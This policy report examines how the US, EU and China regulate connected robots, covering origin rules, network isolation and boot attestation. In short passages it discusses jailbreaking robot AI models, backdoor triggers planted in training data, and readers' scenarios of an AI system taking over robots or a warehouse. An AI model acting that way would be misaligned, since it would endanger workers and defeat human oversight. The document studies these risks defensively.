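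In *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026), Steptoe expects any tariffs to work together with the FCC's approvals. The firm cites the drone tariffs of August 2026, under which the Commerce Department may take an FCC approval into account when considering tariff relief. A robot maker might therefore satisfy both regimes with one plan to build an American factory.

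### Bills before Congress

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, introduced H.R. 9129, one of two bills called the GUARD Act, in June 2026. It would order agencies to review humanoid and four-legged robots from adversary countries. The FCC would list any product that the agencies found dangerous or failed to review within a year, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026). The July listing already covers new models from every foreign country, which makes much of the bill redundant.

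The other GUARD Act is section 163 of the House's annual defence authorisation bill. It would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots from foreign adversaries, but would exempt industrial robots permanently installed in factories. Cleary Trade Watch expects little practical effect because the Pentagon already has similar purchasing limits.

The American Security Robotics Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced in March 2026, would go further by barring federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots from adversary countries. It would fill a gap, because the FCC listing does not apply to the government's own purchases.

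Neither stand-alone bill appears to have passed Congress by mid-November. The House approved its defence bill on 22 July. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two chambers had yet to negotiate and pass a joint text. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

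### Is the listing protectionism?

Both Beijing and parts of the industry have questioned the FCC listing. *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026) reports that Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, expects it to slow American work on AI-driven robots, because start-ups and researchers will lose access to future low-cost Chinese machines before comparable Western ones exist. American makers would still depend on imported motors, gears and batteries, and China produces more than 90% of the world's rare-earth permanent magnets, which robot joints use. Stieler also notes that years of restrictions on DJI drones have not produced an American rival for the mass market.

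Rueben Scriven of Interact Analysis doubts that the listing will hurt Chinese companies much in the short term, since most Chinese humanoid makers have not entered the American market. It could do more harm to American firms that planned to build their robots abroad.

Supporters reply that the danger comes from the Chinese state's power over companies in its territory. Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the component maker Novanta, argues that banning one or two companies would therefore not be enough. Evan Beard, who runs the American industrial robot maker Standard Bots, calls the listing one of the strongest technology-security actions in modern US history. He also says foreign subsidies would otherwise let Chinese firms dominate robotics as they did solar power. His company has just raised $200 million to expand its American production, so it would gain from less foreign competition.

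The FCC says its listing applies to every country, which answers the complaint that it singles out China but weakens the security case. If the danger is Beijing's influence, a robot from Sweden or South Korea does not pose it, and American officials have already written a narrower rule for connected vehicles. The requirement for new jobs and factory space has much more to do with industrial policy than with hacking. The agencies could point to real flaws, but a domestic-content test is a poor way to find them.

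Origin rules can reduce imports. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% in a year after DJI's listing, according to Tom's Hardware. With fewer imported machines in use, a foreign supplier that abused its access would have fewer targets, and less data would leave the country.

### What Europe requires

The EU regulates how products behave, and its main law for connected robots is the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers almost all hardware and software that can exchange data with another device or a network. The Machinery Regulation covers physical safety, including harm that an attacker causes deliberately. For road vehicles, United Nations regulations R155 and R156 set similar rules on cybersecurity and software updates. Engineers can also use two international standards, ISO 10218 for the safety of industrial robots and IEC 62443 for the security of industrial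 control systems.

| Rule | What the maker must show, and to whom | From when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Evidence of secure design and a signed declaration, on file for market inspectors; an outside assessor for some higher-risk products | Reports of exploited flaws since 11 September 2026; everything else from 11 December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; recall |
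| EU Machinery Regulation | A risk assessment and a declaration of safety, on file for market inspectors; an outside assessor for certain machine-learning safety functions | 20 January 2027 | Each member state sets its own fines; recall |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Working systems for managing security and updates, to a national approval authority | In the EU, new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 | No approval, so no sale; EU fines of up to €30,000 a vehicle |
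| ISO 10218:2025 | Safe design of industrial robots and robot cells, to customers or a private certifier | Voluntary since publication in 2025 | None of its own |
| IEC 62443 | Secure development and security functions, to customers or a private certifier | Voluntary | None of its own |

The Cyber Resilience Act would have covered most of the flaws that researchers found at DJI and Unitree. It bans makers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and requires secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access. A factory password like the Go2's would not meet these requirements. Makers must also list the software components in their products and supply security updates for at least five years, unless people normally use the product for a shorter time.

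The act counts the maker's cloud service as part of the product if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. DJI would therefore have to cover the Romo's message broker in its security assessment.

The act is less clear about unauthorised connections. It requires makers to process only the data that the product needs for its purpose, and regulators could use this rule against the G1, which secretly sends data to China. Unitree might reply that it needs battery and joint readings to maintain the robot. The act does not forbid robots from contacting servers in any particular country.

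When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty applies only if someone has used the flaw maliciously. Azdoufal's access to DJI's vacuum cleaners would probably not have triggered it, because he meant no harm.

Most robots appear to fall into the act's ordinary category, for which the maker checks its own work. An inspector may ask for the file later, but nobody outside the company has to see it before the robot goes on sale. A careless maker could overlook the kind of fault that Laflamme found in the G1, though heavy fines give companies a reason to check more carefully.

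Robots on the European market before December 2027 do not have to meet the new design requirements unless the maker substantially changes them. After that date, every new unit must comply, even if the model is old. American law is more lenient on this point, since a company can keep producing a model that the FCC authorised before the listing.

Since 1 August 2025, rules under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive have required internet-connected radio devices, including humanoid robots with Wi-Fi, to protect networks and personal data. The rules contain much less on how makers should handle flaws discovered after the sale.

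The Machinery Regulation treats hacking as a physical safety risk. A machine's control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation, and the machine must keep evidence of interference with safety-critical software. These rules cover an intruder who makes a robot's arm swing at a worker, but not one who only watches through its cameras.

An outside body has to examine a machine if a self-evolving machine-learning system performs one of its safety functions, such as detecting a person and stopping the motors. A factory robot whose AI model plans every movement can go without this examination if a conventional circuit stops it. This design is sensible for a robot in a fenced cell, but it is harder to apply to a humanoid, which can fall on somebody when a circuit cuts its power.

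### What carmakers have to prove

UN Regulations 155 and 156, which cover vehicles, are stricter than any rule that applies to robots, because a government authority checks the carmaker before the vehicle goes on sale. The carmaker must first show that it can find and manage cyber risks over a vehicle's whole life, and the authority then issues a certificate that lasts three years. Next, the carmaker must show, for each type of vehicle, that it has assessed the threats and dealt with them. After that, it must report to the authority at least once a year on the attacks it has seen.

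Regulation 156 adds a similar check on updates. The carmaker must protect updates against tampering, ensure that a failed installation leaves the car safe, and record which software belongs to each approved type. When AGIBOT sends a new AI model to a fleet of humanoids, no authority has examined its update system in this way.

Losing the right to sell a product can matter more than a fine. Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's old electronics did not meet Regulation 155 and the company chose not to redesign them. The regulations apply only in countries that have adopted them, and the United States has not.

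### Two voluntary standards

ISO 10218 sets safety requirements for manufacturers of industrial robots and for the installers who build work cells around them. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. Ignoring the standard is not in itself illegal, but buyers often write it into contracts, and after an accident a company that ignored it would have to explain why it did not follow accepted practice. The standard suits robot arms in factories much better than humanoids in shops, and ISO has begun work on a separate standard for robots that must balance to stay upright.

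IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for the equipment that runs factories, power stations and other plants. It sets requirements for the company that makes a controller, the firm that installs it and the plant that operates it. Covering all three is useful because a secure controller can still end up on an open network with its password left in plain view.

The standard grades protection by the kind of attacker it should stop. Level 1 covers accidents and casual misuse, level 2 covers simple deliberate attacks, and level 3 covers attackers with specialist knowledge of industrial systems. Level 4 covers attackers who also have extensive resources and strong motivation, and it is the only level that comes close to describing a capable adversary. A certificate is therefore hard to interpret without its level, and a plant owner who wants to save money has a reason to choose a low one.

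### China's rules and standards

Since January 2026, new vehicle types in China have had to meet a mandatory national cybersecurity standard that resembles Regulation 155. China has no comparable requirement for humanoids. In early 2026, a technical committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a framework of standards for humanoids and other AI-driven robots, and one of its six parts covers safety and ethics. The framework sets out which standards industry should write. It does not require companies to prove anything to a regulator, and it carries no fines.

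General law still applies to Chinese robot makers. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to protect their networks and products, and since January 2026 the most serious violations have carried fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Under rules from 2021, a maker that learns of a security flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days.

This reporting duty is broader than the European one, because it covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet. It can help the state protect Chinese users. It also lets the state learn early of flaws in Chinese robots abroad, perhaps before a patch exists, which supports Little's argument about Beijing's power over companies. A European or American security rule could require Unitree to fix such a flaw, but could not stop Unitree from reporting it in China.

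### The same flaw in a domestic robot

The FCC listing would not cover a humanoid that an American company built entirely from American parts, even if it had the same Bluetooth flaws as Unitree's robots, because it would be a domestic end product. The company would still need an ordinary radio authorisation, but that does not depend on how the robot handles its encryption keys.

Some American law could apply after the robot is sold. California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that mislead customers about security. But neither California nor the FTC checks every robot before it is sold. From December 2027, selling the same robot in the EU would be illegal wherever its parts came from, because it has a well-known kind of flaw.

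Security rules rely on the maker's willingness to comply, so they do little against a supplier that signs a malicious update under pressure from its government. An origin rule can keep that supplier out of the market in advance, though the FCC's version does so only when the supplier's robots fail the domestic-content test. European security rules offer much more protection against hijacking by outsiders, while a rule like the one for connected vehicles has a better chance of preventing abuse by the supplier itself.

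Country-of-origin rules and the Cyber Resilience Act are both poorly suited to jailbreaks. A cleverly worded request can jailbreak an American robot as readily as a Chinese one, and the Act does not define how often an AI model may comply with such requests before its maker has broken the law. The safety-filter attacks of October 2026 are even harder to cover under these rules, because every request in them is legitimate.

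Existing law barely addresses autonomous mass production. Governments limit the numbers of some vehicles, but none of these rules caps, for safety reasons, how many robots a company may make or operate. The proposed cut in research imports from 4,000 to 40 concerns unauthorised foreign equipment. If the president imposed quotas under Proclamation 11077, they would restrict imports but not the number of robots made in American factories. China's economic planning agency warned in November 2025 that more than 150 companies were making humanoids, many of them similar, but it was worried about a wasteful investment bubble.

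American policy currently encourages more production. The proclamation raises the possibility of incentives for new robot factories, and a foreign maker seeking conditional approval must promise to establish or expand manufacturing in the United States. A plant where robots build other robots could satisfy that promise if the company also met its hiring commitments.

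## Can a robot or a factory be kept off forbidden networks?

Neither the FCC listing nor the Cyber Resilience Act specifies which servers a robot may contact after purchase. A law could specify this, and owners can already block most known connections with ordinary equipment. Hidden connections are much harder to rule out. Stricter limits also deprive the owner of benefits such as prompt security updates or the ability to stop a faulty fleet remotely.

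### Disclosure and allow-lists

The mildest rule would require the manufacturer to list every radio, SIM card and network socket in a robot, including any that are switched off when it ships, and every server address the robot uses, with the reason for each. This would not block any connections, but the owner could check the robot against the list, and a message to an unlisted server would be evidence of a breach. The owner would lose nothing, but the manufacturer would have to update the list whenever it moved to new servers.

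An allow-list enforces that declaration by having a firewall block all network traffic except to and from approved addresses. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *2025CTIME Chinese Cranes Special Edition* (2025) recommends this setting for port cranes. It would have stopped the G1's regular reports to China if the owner had left their destination off the list. The main drawback is upkeep, because a robot loses a service when the maker changes an address and nobody updates the firewall.

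Attackers can get in through an approved server. *Sungrow-Cloud* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports that a login flaw exposed accounts, including administrator accounts, on the cloud service of Sungrow, a Chinese maker of solar inverters. Inverters convert the output of solar panels into electricity for the grid. Sungrow has fixed the flaw.

The security firm Jakkaru found a similar weakness in small inverters from another Chinese maker, AP Systems. An attacker could have installed altered firmware on about 100,000 of them through their normal cloud link, according to pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026). AP Systems repaired the flaw. Jakkaru's managing director estimated that an AI model had cut the work of breaking in from about three days to one hour. An allow-list would probably not have stopped either attack, because the inverters need to accept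 traffic from their maker's servers.

### Separate networks and one-way links

A factory can also put its robots on their own network, a practice called segmentation. The robots, their controllers and a local fleet server share one network, the office computers use another, and a guarded gateway connects the two. If a clerk opens a malicious email, it puts the office computers at risk without directly exposing the robots.

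The standard American reference on such networks is *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). In Industrial Cyber's *Adapting NIST SP 800-82r3 to tackle complexity of cyber threats*, Christian Hager of Fend, which sells network security equipment, says the guide makes a major case for segmentation as one of the easiest ways to protect machines already in operation.

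Segmentation costs money and is inconvenient, and staff often find ways round it. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command found that crane technicians commonly install their own remote access because the computers are as high up as the top of a 20-storey building and the lifts are slow. Some ports also keep an outside link because a vendor's cloud service reads container numbers from camera images. Robot owners would have similar reasons to make exceptions. Government guidance published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, therefore tells plant operators to assume that an intruder has already got in.

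Attackers can also target equipment near a protected machine. In late December 2025, attackers used data-wiping malware against 30 renewable energy sites in Poland. They damaged substation equipment but left the inverters alone, according to pv magazine's *Solar cyber threats expand, but inverters still stay in the crosshairs* (2026). A robot network needs locked cabinets as well as a firewall, because attackers can also connect to equipment in person. Jay Johnson of the security firm DERSec warns in the same article that an attacker could reach inverters by cutting a fence and plugging in a laptop.

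A one-way link, or data diode, is stricter than a firewall because the hardware prevents traffic in one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no transmitter, so an intruder cannot reverse the flow by changing the software. Many network programs need replies to work, so a computer at each end has to imitate the program on the other side.

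The direction of a one-way link determines which danger it stops. An outward link lets production counts and fault logs leave the factory but keeps commands out. A robot could still spy by sending out pictures, and the owner loses remote repair and automatic updates. An inward link lets updates enter and keeps data from leaving, but a malicious update can enter too, and the maker no longer receives diagnostics. Using one link in each direction restores a two-way connection, though the owner can limit each link to a few types of file.

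### Control only by someone on site

Readers of Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, discussed a stricter limit in response to his essay on AI takeover. One reader suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another thought it would be enough to forbid controlling repair robots over the internet. On-site operators would control them instead, each handling up to ten robots, which the reader considered economically viable.

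This rule would block attacks like those on DJI and Unitree, provided the robots ignored outside commands. The owner would lose access to remote experts and have to pay staff near the machines. It is less clear how much those staff would control. If each robot needed a decision every 50 seconds, roughly the pace at which Figure 02 loaded parts at BMW, an operator with ten robots would have five seconds per decision. The AI model would therefore choose most movements while the operator watched for trouble.

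The reader who wanted to ban dexterous robots replied that the on-site rule would prevent an AI takeover only if governments could enforce it worldwide. Companies would have strong economic reasons to break it. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether a robot had a wireless internet connection, but could more easily see human-level dexterity.

The reply is convincing about takeover, because a hostile AI system could use robots in any country that allowed remote control. It matters less for ordinary hijacking, because a warehouse in Ohio would be safer from remote intruders even if no other country adopted the rule.

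An operator may also fail to notice that the system is giving bad orders. Another reader in the same discussion imagined an AI system taking over an Amazon warehouse and sending goods wherever it chose, while the workers kept packing whatever the software assigned them. A robot operator who relied on the same software could make the same mistake.

### No radio at all

The strictest rule would require removing the Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile-network hardware. Staff would install updates through a cable or through data contacts in the charging dock. If neither connected to an outside network, this would block remote commands and live spying. Removing Bluetooth would also stop the attack that could pass between Unitree robots without crossing a firewall.

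A robot without radio has to do all its computing on board. The Body Problem's *Designed In*, an essay on connected robots, notes that Matic's home robots already handle perception, navigation and decisions this way. A single floor cleaner can work without radio, but warehouse robots commonly use it to divide up jobs and avoid blocking each other. Removing the radio would also remove any wireless emergency stop.

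A ban on radios would have to cover machines with empty sockets, since somebody could add a modem after the inspection. The FCC faced this problem with foreign-made inverters. Its updated guidance covers any grid-connected inverter that contains wired or wireless remote communication hardware or is built to accept it, according to pv magazine's *US updates foreign inverter ban to include wired devices* (2026). The same wording in a robot law could cover almost every machine with a USB port.

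### Stuxnet and the limits of an air gap

Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuges although the plant at Natanz had strong network defences. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) explains that the attackers infected contractors with legitimate access, who unknowingly carried the malware inside on laptops and USB sticks. An early version needed somebody to open an infected file in the engineering software. A later version could copy itself across trusted networks and used stolen digital certificates to pass as legitimate software.

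In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers that the attackers used to monitor and change the campaign, but this did not stop the attack because Stuxnet could carry on without instructions. Langner argues that the attackers could not have called it off. An air gap therefore helps little once malware is inside. One version of Stuxnet hid the sabotage by replaying a 21-second recording of normal sensor data to the control room in a loop.

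The defences at Natanz still made the attack so expensive that most criminals would have looked for an easier target. Langner believes it took the resources of a state to gather the intelligence, get inside and test the malware, probably on working centrifuges filled with uranium gas. He estimates that the attack delayed Iran's programme by two years.

Robots have less of this protection because they are standard products. An attacker can buy a common warehouse robot and rehearse on it. Langner expected later attackers to prefer standard equipment for this reason, and thought they could do without a state's resources if they accepted less precise results.

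### How an inspector would look for a hidden link

The most direct check is to take a robot apart and compare every circuit board and antenna with the maker's drawings, looking for parts that should not be there. But a radio can share a chip with other functions, so an inspector might find a legitimate purpose for the chip and miss the radio. Software can also leave the radio switched off until later.

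Taking machines apart is also slow, so inspectors can check only a sample. Suppose a maker hid a modem in one robot out of every hundred. An inspector who opened 30 robots at random would have a 26% chance of picking at least one with a modem (1 − 0.99³⁰). Raising that chance to 95% would require opening about 300. If one robot in ten had a modem, a sample of 30 would include at least one about 96% of the time.

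Radio measurement can cover more machines because nobody has to open them. The inspector puts the robot in a shielded room, runs it through its normal work and records what it transmits. This can miss a dormant radio, which could be waiting for a date, a location or a signal. A mobile modem normally listens for a phone mast before it transmits, so a room that keeps out phone signals can also keep the modem silent. The inspector can set up an artificial mast to prompt the modem, but cannot try every possible trigger. Even if the radio transmits, encryption may make its messages look like ordinary diagnostics.

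Traffic capture means recording everything the robot sends over the owner's network. It shows each message's destination, size and timing. It revealed the G1's reports within minutes, but it would not detect a modem with its own mobile connection, or a link that opened only once a month. Encrypted messages can't be read unless the maker supplies the keys, so a robot could hide pictures among permitted reports to an approved server.

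Using all of these methods makes a hidden link less likely to escape, but a clean result cannot prove that there is none.

### The evidence from inverters, buses and cranes

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters, and others, including mobile radios, in some batteries. The report, reprinted in The Watch, a journal for military and security professionals, relied on two unnamed people who would not identify the makers or say how many devices the experts had found. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*.

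The US Department of Energy then inspected about 30 inverters and found "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality". Nichola Groom of Reuters reported the result in February 2026, adding that two inverters differed from their documentation but that the department considered the differences unintentional and harmless. The department did not publish its analysis, and 30 inverters are a small sample of a very large market, so the earlier claim has been neither proven nor disproven.

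Investigators in Denmark separately found undocumented components in imported energy equipment, which made the story look stronger than it was. A Danish trade group later said the case did not involve solar power and was unrelated to the American reports, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices in Chinese* (2026). The FCC still added foreign-made inverters to the Covered List in July 2026, months after the department's finding, according to PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*. The German broadcaster DW knew of no case in which anyone had used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

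The Norwegian bus test produced clearer evidence. Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. It tested them in a disused mine, where no mobile signal could interfere, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025).

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* says that Yutong could access its bus's control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Yutong used this access for updates and diagnostics, but in theory could also use it to stop the bus. The bus's cameras had no internet connection. ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* says that VDL's bus could receive updates only through a physical connection.

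Ruter proved that the access existed, but did not report that Yutong had ever misused it or that testers had stopped a bus through it. Some newspapers claimed more than this, and electrive criticises a German outlet for saying the investigation had shown that China could remotely control and stop 850 Norwegian buses. Yutong disputes even the theoretical risk, saying that updates need the operator's approval and do not affect vehicle control, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. That is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the battery and power system.

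Ruter also found that all outside communication with the bus's critical systems passed through one point, so it could easily isolate them, or hold back incoming updates and inspect them first. Fortune (2025) reports that Ruter planned stricter security requirements as well. Ruter expects future buses to be harder to isolate because their systems will be more closely connected. Humanoid robots may already have this problem, since many have several radios and depend on one computer for both communication and movement.

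In March 2024 a US House inquiry reported that the Coast Guard had found an undocumented modem on a crane from the Chinese state-owned company ZPMC. It was on the spreader, the part that grips containers, and did not appear on the electrical drawings. Port officials could not explain why it was there. Coast Guard Cyber Command says the modem was connected to a computer with full control of the spreader and bypassed the port's network defences. It had no role in normal operation, and modems of this kind have since been removed from the cranes.

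Nobody has shown publicly that China's government ordered the modem or that anyone used it to attack a port. Lin (2024), in *ZPMC-made cranes pose no cybersecurity threat, says company*, reports that ZPMC denied its cranes were a cybersecurity risk. The modem may have been a commercial extra, because the Coast Guard lists such modems among "upgrades" that were not in the original contract or that the owner had not noticed. The Coast Guard also found modems in the cranes' lifts, where they were obviously useful for calling for help if somebody got stuck.

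The American Association of Port Authorities objected to the talk of "spy cranes", citing a Coast Guard admiral's sworn testimony, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ports Provide Context Refuting Overblown Reports of “Chinese Spy Cranes”* (2024). *Study of Cybersecurity and National Security Threats* (2024), by the US Maritime Administration (MARAD), supports part of the association's case. It reports that the Coast Guard had assessed more than 92 ZPMC cranes without finding weaknesses unique to foreign machines. Poor passwords, unpatched computers and badly separated networks were common across port equipment. MARAD repeatedly asked officials whether anyone knew of a foreign crane being actively exploited, and they always said no.

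The Coast Guard's later report gives two reasons for caution about that answer. Most of its missions looked for weaknesses rather than intruders, and a skilled intruder would use the crane's built-in functions, which are hard to tell from normal work without good records. Even so, the inverter, bus and crane cases give more reason to worry about declared maintenance links than about secret radios, because researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can abuse a maker's official service.

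### A warehouse with 200 robots

The table compares four arrangements for a warehouse that runs 200 robots day and night and receives a software update every month, assuming that a technician needs 20 minutes to update a robot by cable.

| Arrangement | Monthly update | The maker finds a dangerous fault at night | An intruder controls the maker's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet connection | Reaches all 200 robots automatically | The maker can stop the fleet in seconds | Can send commands to the whole fleet |
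| Allow-list that includes the maker | The same | The same | The same |
| Separate network with a local fleet server | Staff bring in one file, test it and release it | The maker phones, and the shift manager stops the fleet | Cannot send commands, but may be able to corrupt an update |
| No radio | About 67 hours of technicians' work | The maker phones, and staff stop robots one by one | Cannot send commands, but may be able to corrupt an update |

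The separate network keeps most of the benefits of a connection, with modest drawbacks. Staff could try each update on ten robots for a week before releasing it to the other 190. The remote stop would depend on somebody answering the phone, so the maker and the warehouse would need to agree an emergency number and test it.

On-site control would cost much more. At one operator for every ten robots, the warehouse would need 20 operators at any time. Covering all 168 hours of the week with people who work 40 hours would take 84 employees, before allowing for holidays. At $50,000 a year each, their wages would come to $4.2 million a year, or $21,000 per robot. The reader who proposed the ratio was thinking of repair robots, which do skilled work and would probably be fewer in number. The rule could remove much of the reason for buying robots that carry boxes.

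Isolation also slows learning from rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs on average once in a million hours of robot operation. The warehouse's robots work a combined 4,800 hours a day, so the fault would occur there about once every seven months. A maker that collected data from 10,000 such robots would see it about every four days and could warn everyone. A one-way outward link would let the warehouse send fault logs to the maker without accepting commands, although the owner would have to remove pictures and floor plans first.

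Delaying updates leaves known flaws open for longer, which is why the FCC waived its ban on updates for listed robots. But the delay matters less when the separate network already blocks the attacker's route. For example, a flaw in the maker's internet service is much less dangerous to robots that cannot reach the internet. A Bluetooth flaw is still urgent because a visitor or another robot in the building could exploit it, so staff should switch Bluetooth off whenever they do not need it.

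Testing an update has limits too. The Body Problem describes a hypothetical logistics company whose 300 robots receive an update to their AI model. The robots grasp objects better in the maker's tests but move 12% more slowly in certain aisles, and the company has no way to predict this. A week's trial in the warehouse's own aisles would have a good chance of revealing the slowdown, but it would probably miss a hidden trigger planted in the model's training data.

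For most warehouses, the best compromise is a separate network with a local fleet server, but owners can adopt it only if the robots work without the maker's cloud. A regulator could make this possible by requiring makers to supply updates as files, provide a stop control that works on the local network, and fit physical switches for radios. An inspector could test these requirements by unplugging the warehouse's internet line and checking whether the robots keep working.

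## Can a regulator know what software a robot is running?

A firewall controls where a robot's messages go, but it does not show which program the robot is running. A regulator can get strong evidence of which programs a robot loaded at start-up if the chip that signs the evidence is sound and its key is still secret. Predicting the robot's behaviour from that evidence is much harder.

### Secure boot, link by link

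The checks rely on hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. To sign a program, the maker computes its hash and processes it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

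When somebody switches on a robot with secure boot, the processor first runs a small program in read-only memory, which nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. That program and the public key stored with it are the root of trust. The program runs the bootloader, which starts the operating system, only if the bootloader's signature is valid. The bootloader then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can check the control software and the AI model. A robot with this chain would reject the kind of altered firmware that the Go2 accepted.

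Most PCs and servers use a version called UEFI Secure Boot, and robots built around similar computers can use it too. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) explains that the device checks each program against two lists. The deny list identifies programs that vendors no longer trust, and the allow list identifies those that may run. A program on neither list does not run. Some devices check fewer programs to start faster, so two robots with secure boot may not have the same protection.

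Secure boot has failed several times, usually because of a badly managed key or a flaw in approved software. In the PKFail case, vendors shipped devices that still trusted test keys, some of which had become public. The BlackLotus malware exploited a flaw in a genuine Windows bootloader to bypass the checks, though infected machines still showed secure boot as active. Vendors could not quickly block all the vulnerable bootloaders because the list of their hashes was too long to fit in many devices' memory.

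Keys also expire. The certificates that Microsoft issued for Secure Boot in 2011 expired between June and October 2026. Computers without the replacement certificates still start but cannot receive new boot-level protections, according to the University of Wisconsin's *Microsoft Secure Boot Certificate Expiration 2026*. A factory arm can outlast its certificates, so its maker needs a way to replace them that an attacker cannot use.

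Secure boot works only inside the machine and, as the NSA points out, cannot by itself prove its state to an outsider. That proof requires a record of what the robot loaded.

### Measured boot

Measured boot creates this record. Before each program runs, the program before it computes its hash, called a measurement, and sends it to a separate security chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip combines the measurement with the number already in one of its registers:

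new value = hash(old value, measurement of the next program)

Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. According to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of a widely used open-source firmware, this operation is the only way to change it. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

A toy version with two-digit numbers shows how the record works. Suppose the register starts at 0, and for each new measurement the "hash" multiplies the register's value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits.

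| Program about to run | Its measurement | Register after a normal start | Register if someone altered the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Kernel | 45 (46 if altered) | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, so 29 | 7 × 12 + 46 = 130, so 30 |
| Robot control program | 30 | 7 × 29 + 30 = 233, so 33 | 7 × 30 + 30 = 240, so 40 |

The bootloader measured the altered kernel before it ran, so the kernel cannot remove its own measurement. With this toy rule, it could still return the register to 33 by submitting a false measurement of 53. A real hash function prevents this, because nobody can work out which measurement would produce a chosen result.

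The final number does not show which program changed, so the firmware also keeps an event log, which lists every measurement in order. A checker repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the register. If they match, the log is complete and the checker can look up each program it lists; otherwise, somebody has edited the log.

### Challenge and signed report

Remote attestation sends the record to someone outside the robot. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the standard description in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. They separate the device that produces the evidence from the verifier that checks it and the party that acts on the result. A regulator could check the evidence itself or rely on a testing laboratory.

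The verifier first sends the robot a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has never used before. The robot's security chip signs the nonce together with the register values, using a key that should never leave the chip. The verifier checks the signature and uses the chip maker's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It then checks that the nonce matches the one it sent and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of approved programs.

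Without a nonce, a new number that the verifier chooses for each request, an intruder could replay an old report. Suppose a robot runs approved software in January and signs a report. In March an intruder installs altered software and answers every request with the January report. The signature is still valid, but the report does not contain the number that the verifier chose in March, so the verifier can reject it.

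A recent signature does not guarantee recent measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may have stored the values at start-up, long before it signed them. A warehouse robot that works day and night might restart only once a month, so a regulator who wants recent measurements should order a restart first. Even then, the robot's state could change just after it signs.

The verifier also has to know which robot answered. An intruder could forward the challenge from an altered robot to an unaltered one, which would sign a report that its software is unaltered. To prevent this, a regulator could keep a register linking each robot's serial number to its attestation key, and an inspector could confirm the link during a visit.

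A humanoid's joint controllers, radios and cameras may each run their own firmware, which a report from the main computer does not necessarily cover. RFC 9334 has each part of such a device produce its own evidence and one lead part collect it, as some network routers do. This works only for parts designed to produce evidence, so it would not cover a hidden modem.

Network isolation makes attestation harder. If a factory's only link is one-way and outward, a remote verifier cannot send the robots a challenge. The robots could sign the current time instead, but they would need a clock that an intruder could not change. For many sites, it would be simpler to run the verifier on the local fleet server and let an inspector collect the signed results.

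The reports are sensitive because a list of robots with outdated firmware would help an attacker choose targets. A regulator that collected reports from every robot in a country would have to guard them well.

### Updates that need more than one key

A report shows what a robot loaded, but a stolen signing key could make malicious software look approved. The Update Framework (TUF) reduces this risk by dividing the authority to release an update among several keys. Uptane, a standard that adapts TUF for cars, uses four signing roles:

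- Root lists the valid keys for every role and revokes old ones.
- Targets gives the hash and size of each update file.
- Snapshot lists the files released together, so an attacker cannot mix old and new ones.
- Timestamp states whether anything new is available, which makes it harder to hide a security update from the vehicle.

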